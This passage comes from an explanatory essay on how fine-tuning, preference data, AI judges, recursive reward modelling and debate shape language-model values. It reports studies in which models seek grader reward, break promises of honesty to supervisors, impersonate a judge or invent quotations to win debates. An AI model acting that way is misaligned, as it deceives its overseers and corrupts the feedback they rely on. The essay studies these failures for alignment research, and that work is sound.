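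The demonstrations changed the models' stances quickly. Training one Llama model on real conversations with chatbots raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was near its peak after about a tenth of the training. Training it on synthetic instructions instead raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Both shifts matched the data, where about 72% of the relevant conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant instructions were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

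Training on two widely used sets of preference comparisons then changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, and most were, but one training method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the general stability to the comparisons themselves, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style. If both drafts of an answer favour more immigration, we can't tell from a person's choice between them whether that person agrees.

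To create a contrast, the team had a model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The effect of these comparisons depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, labels favouring the supportive answers raised one model's support on immigration by 53 points. When the team swapped the labels, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. The model already leaned towards support before this training, so the same amount of data had more effect when the labels agreed with that prior than when they opposed it.

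Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, barely changed anything, even with the contrasting data. Its objective includes a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

KL is the divergence that measured how far a learner moved from its prior in the PAC-Bayes bound. The probabilities that maximise this objective have a familiar form:

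new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

This is Bayes' rule with the reward in place of the evidence, and β determines how much the reward counts. Suppose a model supports a policy in nine answers out of ten, and the reward model scores opposition one point higher. If β is 1, the ideal new model still supports the policy 77% of the time. If β is 0.1, the reward shifts the odds against the policy by a factor of about 22,000, and the ideal new model almost never supports it. Bhatia and colleagues confirmed that a smaller β lets values move further. Developers using this method choose how strong the prior is, so they partly control how many comparisons are needed to override it.

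### Why a small dataset gives way

The results so far suggest that a small amount of the right data can outweigh a large prior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, approach the question from the other side and argue that the smaller dataset is the one at risk. They consider a large dataset, such as pretraining text, a much smaller one for alignment, and a still smaller amount of further training. Let k be the size of the large dataset divided by that of the alignment dataset. According to their theorem, as the further training grows,

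rate of change in fit to the alignment data ≈ constant × k × rate of change in fit to the pretraining data

If a model is trained on a thousand times as much pretraining text as alignment data, further training disturbs its fit to the alignment data on the order of a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on a stiff spring joined end to end with a weak one, where nearly all the stretching happens in the weak spring.

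The theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text. This is sound, because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. The other assumptions are more doubtful. The proof has the model compress all three datasets as a single pool, so their order makes no difference, whereas real training happens in stages and the order matters. The proof also assumes that the datasets are statistically independent, although an alignment dataset and the web text before it share a language and many subjects. It further assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve, with the same parameters. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

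The direction of the change is also less certain than the ratio. The paper measures fit as a constant minus the length of the compressed text, so fit rises when compression improves, but the paper treats a rise as damage. The evidence for damage therefore has to come mainly from Ji and colleagues' experiments, in which aligned models tended to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour under further training.

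The theorem is better evidence about what a model retains from training than about which motive it acts on. Its measure is compression, or how well a model predicts a body of text, and a model can still predict documents about clerks who follow a charter after it has stopped acting like those clerks. The theorem appears to conflict with the voyage experiment because the charter documents were by far the larger dataset, so the 164 examples should hardly have changed what the model learned from them. By the theorem's measure, perhaps they didn't, since the model could still recite and endorse the charter.

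The theorem also implies a problem for developers who want to change a model's prior. Even hundreds of millions of tokens of good documents are a small dataset compared with pretraining, so if the theorem is roughly right, further training will tend to bring back the older prior, including its villains and ordinary human selfishness.

### What a grader teaches

Training on unrelated subjects may still contain a signal about goals. Developers train reasoning models on huge numbers of tasks that a program or another model scores, and they reward whatever the grader accepts. A model can therefore succeed either by trying to do the task well or by working out what the grader will accept.

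Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through actions its designers didn't intend. Meinke (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but refrains because it expects a grader to notice, so its good conduct depends on that expectation.

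A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The training data then fit either motive, just as the newsletters fit both "bulk mail" and "uninteresting mail". To separate the motives, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy was then given a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest.

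The test used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that taught skills and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the training.

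Højmark and colleagues also tried harmless choices of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 tests, later versions increasingly took the grader's side against users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed little over the run, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general.

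The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and it may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models went through different reinforcement learning, so the effect may depend on the amount of reinforcement learning or the kind of tasks used.

Several groups are trying to explain why such a trait would spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A very simple case gives an idea of how a prior enters into this. Suppose a model tries to please the grader on a fraction p of its attempts and does the task as intended on the rest, and that pleasing the grader earns Δ more reward on average.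 In the most basic form of reinforcement learning, the logarithm of the odds of pleasing the grader then changes at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p) × Δ

If the grader never makes a mistake, Δ is zero and the odds stay at their prior value. If it sometimes accepts bad work, Δ is positive and pleasing the grader becomes more common. A low p slows this down, because the model is rarely rewarded for a strategy it rarely tries. Starting from 1% rather than 10%, it takes about eight times as long to reach 50%. In this case, a low p delays the result of training but doesn't change it unless p is exactly zero. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores related effects of a model's starting point, including one it calls "rich-get-richer".

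More varied tasks may also make a prior easier to override, because thinking about what the grader wants can help with any task, while a trick that fools one program is useless elsewhere. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominate even from a low starting probability. The boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so multiplying the diversity by some fixed amount offsets each tenfold cut in the starting probability. If real training works the same way, a prior against reward-seeking would be hard to preserve, since developers can produce new checkable tasks far more cheaply than trustworthy judgements. The evidence for this effect is still mostly mathematical.

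The OpenAI experiment seems to suggest the opposite, because scores on nearly all its chat tests improved as the models trained on mathematics and programming. Better reasoning may have helped them understand what good conduct required. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model would also do well on alignment tests if it could guess what the tests rewarded, so scores alone can't settle which explanation is right.

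### When the later data leave a question open

Differences in what the later data implied about the value in question explain much of the disagreement between these studies. When the later data conflicted with the value, a few examples were often enough to change behaviour. Documents may therefore not protect a model from flawed training data, but people can also correct a bad prior cheaply if they know what is wrong with it. At $1.30 each, 164 human judgements cost about $213. The main expense is finding cases where the right motive and the wrong one lead to different actions.

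Where later training supported the value, the prior's advantage tended to last, as it did when Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their Claude models to be harmless. Such training can also produce much of the improvement by itself. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and again found that rewarding good traits improved behaviour on other tests of alignment. Results were much weaker on the other models they tried. They suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

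The least settled case is later training that has no bearing on the value. Bayes' rule implies that such training should leave the prior unchanged, and the charter model still followed its documents after training on thousands of ambiguous assignments. But the animal documents lost nearly all their advantage after training on instructions that never mentioned animals. A neural network stores everything in the same weights, so learning one thing can damage another even when the two are logically unrelated. The damage probably depends on how the model learned the value and how strong the later training is, but these studies differ in too many ways to tell which matters more.

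All this weakens the claim that priors decide values. Step (1) is about *informative* data, but step (3) is about *trustworthy* data, and informative data can overcome a prior whether or not anyone should trust them. If training for skills also rewards a motive, then evidence that shapes a model's values is plentiful, but some of it is wrong. Priors would then have less influence than step (4) suggests, and the resulting values could be worse than the ones the priors favored.

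A prior can still decide questions that later training leaves open, but developers have to make sure those questions stay open. Suppose they train the email assistant on a million simulated inboxes, and a program scores it by how many messages it clears. Even if its earlier documents carefully explained why parents want to hear from schools, every simulated message from a school would be an example that conflicts with those documents, and there would be far more than 164 such examples.

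## Can feedback from AI models end the shortage?

A program that counts cleared messages is a bad grader for an email assistant because it ignores what the messages are about. A language model could grade the million simulated inboxes instead, since it can read a school's message and assess whether a parent would want to see it. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues give, a million AI judgements would cost $10,000 to $20,000, compared with $1.3 million for the same number of human judgements.

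This is the start of a good case that the shortage is temporary. Extra computing power doesn't produce more of the woman's approvals, so Sutton's bitter lesson didn't seem to apply to them. But ten times the computing power produces ten times as many AI judgements, and their quality should rise as models improve. If AI judges become good enough, developers can use computation to produce evidence about values, as they already do for mathematics, and step (3) of the argument fails.

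### From principles to labels

The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. People wrote roughly ten principles in ordinary language and a few worked examples, and models did the rest in two stages.

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts that people had designed to provoke harmful replies. It criticised each reply in the light of a principle, rewrote it, and repeated this with other principles. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions.
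2. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices trained a reward model, which scored the assistant's replies during reinforcement learning.

In the inbox example, a principle might be "Don't hide messages about the user's family". The judge would see two ways of handling the school's message and pick the one that fits the principle.

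Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm. Part of the improvement may come from a change in how crowdworkers judged evasive replies. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded them, while those who compared the finished assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The method also still used people's comparisons to train the reward model on helpfulness.

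Bai and colleagues tested the judges on 438 pairs of replies. Larger models picked the better reply more often, and they improved further when they reasoned in writing before choosing. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

AI ratings have since become ordinary practice. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), developers rely substantially on experts' labels, AI ratings or both for skills that programs can't easily check, such as creative writing. For example, some of Olmo 3's comparisons relied on a GPT judge. Claude's rewriting of advice to fit its constitution is a closely related practice.

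### Forty million comparisons

*Skywork-Reward-V2* shows how much comparison data people and models can produce together. The team collected 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and selected 26 million for training. In the first phase, people carefully checked a small set, and language models labelled a larger one using similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as a guide. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and searched for new pairs like those it had got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million comparisons. Reward models and language models then sorted the remaining tens of millions without further human help.

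The best 8-billion-parameter reward model outscored every other open reward model, including ones with 70 billion parameters, on all seven benchmarks. But the small human contribution seems to have mattered a lot. In a test of a single round, filtering new comparisons with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Scores were 0.9 points higher when the language models were shown human-checked examples than when they labeled unaided. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve on the starting model.

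The people needed help too. The table shows the reward model's average score after people had checked comparisons under different conditions.

| What the people had to work with | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new human checking | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| AI-written notes on what a good answer requires | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

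With the full procedure, human checking added 3.2 points, eight times as much as when people saw only the answers. This supports the optimists, since the same number of human judgements became much more valuable, but it doesn't support leaving people out. The team suspects that its AI judges may have been too weak, so stronger ones might narrow the gap.

### Asking better questions

Developers can also use human judgements more carefully. In many comparisons, as with the woman's newsletters, the system could have predicted the answer. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such comparisons. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote sixteen answers. A reward model with a hundred slightly different scoring components predicted which answer in each pair a person would choose, and the system showed a person the pair on which the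 components disagreed most. When the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral". The system also updated both models after every 64 choices, so people kept judging answers from the current model.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system did as well as a standard one with 200,000. At $1.30 a choice, that would save $234,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices could work as well as a billion, but the projection extends their curves far beyond the data.

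A bigger reservation is that no people took part in the experiment. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback both simulated the choices and judged the results. The experiment shows how quickly one model can learn another model's preferences, but real annotators may be harder to learn from. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller saving, with results as good or better from as little as a sixth of the labelled data. In June 2026, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* still described collecting human labels as a key bottleneck.

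A system that chooses its own questions also depends on its prior to identify gaps in its knowledge. The hundred components in Asghari and colleagues' reward model share one pretrained network. If pretraining leads all of them to predict with confidence that people want bulk mail archived, their predictions about the school's message won't differ, so the system won't ask about it.

### Where the information comes from

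When a system chooses its own questions, a person still answers them. With AI feedback, a judge model answers them instead, relying on written principles and whatever it learned in training. Ten principles of 150 characters each can be written in an afternoon and contain about 1,500 bits by the estimate used earlier for English text, the same amount as 7,500 human comparisons at 0.2 bits each. But a million AI labels contain no more information about people than the principles and the judge already had.

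Suppose an AI judge has a prior that people usually want bulk mail archived, and it labels a million emails on the woman's behalf. It would give the same labels whether she cared about bulk or about interest, so the labels shouldn't change the odds between the two, any more than the million newsletters did. But if training treats them as her own approvals, the assistant will become almost certain of a rule that came from the judge's prior and that nobody has checked with her.

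Spreading the judge's prior to the model in training can be worthwhile, because the judge may know more and can work out what a principle implies in cases its author never considered. If pretraining supplies as good a prior over values as Millidge thinks, developers should want to spread it, but they still need a way to check whether it is that good.

AI judges have improved, but not enough for their labels to be trusted without checking. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested how susceptible they are to twelve biases, such as a preference for longer answers. The overall susceptibility rate was 35% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10% for the much newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

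Correcting a known bias can make an AI judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a method that removes a judge's preference for length. The method helps when the extra length is padding, but on one collection of summaries, people rated longer ones higher, and the correction lowered success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Developers need human ratings to know whether the extra length is padding or something people value.

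### What four hundred trusted labels can do

Suppose an AI judge rates a million of an assistant's replies from 0 to 10. Its ratings average 7.6, but people's ratings of the same replies would average 7.5. With that many ratings, almost all of the error in the average comes from the judge's bias of 0.1, so increasing the number to a billion would still leave the error at 0.1.

People rate 400 of the replies, chosen at random, and the developers subtract each human rating from the AI rating of the same reply. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average estimates the bias with a standard error of 0.5/√400, or 0.025. The developers then subtract the estimated bias from 7.6 to get a corrected average.

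Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. With N AI ratings and n trusted ones, the estimate and its 95% confidence interval are

estimate = average AI rating over N replies − average of (AI rating − human rating) over n replies

interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ_d²/n + σ_f²/N)

Here σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences, and σ_f is the standard deviation of the AI ratings. If σ_f is 2, the first term under the root is 0.000625 and the second is 0.000004. More AI ratings can shrink only the second term, which is already negligible. To halve the standard error, the developers need 1,600 trusted ratings instead of 400.

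The AI judge still saves a lot of human work in this example. Without it, reaching a standard error of 0.025 would take 6,400 human ratings, if those ratings also have a standard deviation of 2. But this sixteen-fold saving requires a judge that follows people's ratings closely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of trusted labels by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. Developers of the most capable models often face this limit because they have no better model to use as a judge.

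A bad judge can make the estimate worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a version of the formula for yes-or-no verdicts. If a judge approves a random 90% of replies and people would approve 80%, its bias is again 0.1 and the differences again have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 400 human verdicts, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.025, compared with 0.02 for the human verdicts alone.

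Correcting the judge's average bias also doesn't make its individual labels safe to train on. Suppose a tenth of replies are flattering, and the judge rates those one point too high and the rest accurately. The average bias is 0.1, but subtracting 0.1 from every rating leaves flattering replies with the same one-point advantage, so reinforcement learning will still reward flattery. Developers could estimate the bias separately for each kind of reply, but they would have to recognize flattery as a kind, and if each of twenty kinds needs 400 trusted ratings, they would need 8,000 in all.

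The basic method also requires the trusted sample to be representative. If people can rate short replies but not a plan for the next ten years, all 400 ratings will come from short replies and can't be used to measure the judge's bias on plans. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the two samples differ, but the extension doesn't help when people can't rate the plans at all.

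### Building assistance in steps

One response is to help people judge more than they could alone. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate themselves. That assistant then helps them evaluate a harder task while they train a second assistant on it. The second assistant helps them evaluate an even harder task, and so on.

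"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an AI system that writes a fantasy novel. People would take too long to read and assess every draft, so other assistants summarise the plot, follow the development of the characters and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and people can train the assistants that do them. The procedure works only if evaluation is easier than production and the evaluators cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the ending makes sense, a novel with a nonsensical ending can still satisfy them all.

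People do a smaller share of the evaluation at each step, so it matters whether errors accumulate. Leike and colleagues left this open. A simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose each step adds an error b and carries over a fraction c of the error from the step before:

eₖ = c × eₖ₋₁ + b

If the error starts at zero, with b = 0.1 and c = 0.5, it never exceeds 0.2. If c is 1, the error grows by 0.1 at every step, and if c is 1.2, it reaches about 2.6 after ten steps. Leike and colleagues suggest keeping errors down by training agents to look for one another's mistakes.

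The evidence on c is indirect. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, in which weaker models oversaw stronger ones in four games. In all four, the overseers succeeded less often as the models they oversaw became stronger. This suggests that the steps should be small, but smaller steps require more of them, and each has its own chance of error.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. They hoped that exposing a false argument would be easier than defending one, so that a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone could still pick the right side.

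Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people and several AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated specialised scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often judges chose the true one of two statements before and after the debate.

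| Judges and procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People benefited from debate but not from a single advocate. Results for AI judges were mixed, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the improvement there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

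Even after a debate, people were right much less often than GPT-5.2 had been beforehand, so a human label on a factual question isn't automatically more trustworthy than a model's. But when the question is what the woman wants, her own opinion is much of the evidence. Debate is useful there because she can learn from it something she hadn't noticed, such as that a proposed filter would also hide messages from the school.

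Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps AI judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, reducing the share of bad solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique. The pattern is plausible, but five combinations are too few to establish it.

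The best evidence about training comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge, and used the known answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the judge's scores rose while the model's accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all the model's solutions included text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

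In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and earned a higher reward when the judge rejected them. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train too long. A critic reduces Δ, the extra reward for pleasing the grader instead of doing the task, in the formula for how grader-pleasing behaviour spreads.

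Debaters can still manipulate the judge. When critics could write as much as they liked, they won nearly every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, so the team limited them to between 50 and 150 words. Against a deliberately weakened judge, critics invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Adding a rebuttal helped, although the solver then started using bold type and accusations. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them, and they warn that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to detect on subjective questions than in mathematics.

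### The labels that remain scarce

Debate has been researched much more than it has been used. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight methods in production. AI ratings, by contrast, are already common. They have mostly removed the limits of number and cost, so a developer can get a million judgements about ordinary conduct.

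Judgements whose errors are unrelated to the model's own are harder to get. A judge and an assistant that learned from much the same text may share a mistake, and the judge will then reward it. Using several judges from different developers should help somewhat. Llama and Gemma models, for example, have different leanings, so developers could have people review the cases where the two disagree. But people would not see the cases that every model gets wrong in the same way.

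AI help can also extend people's judgement only to cases where a person could recognise the right answer when shown it. The assistant might propose a new way of running the woman's household, and she may have to live with it for a month before she can know whether she likes it. Until then she can't provide the label, even if two debaters explain the proposal's faults and merits perfectly.
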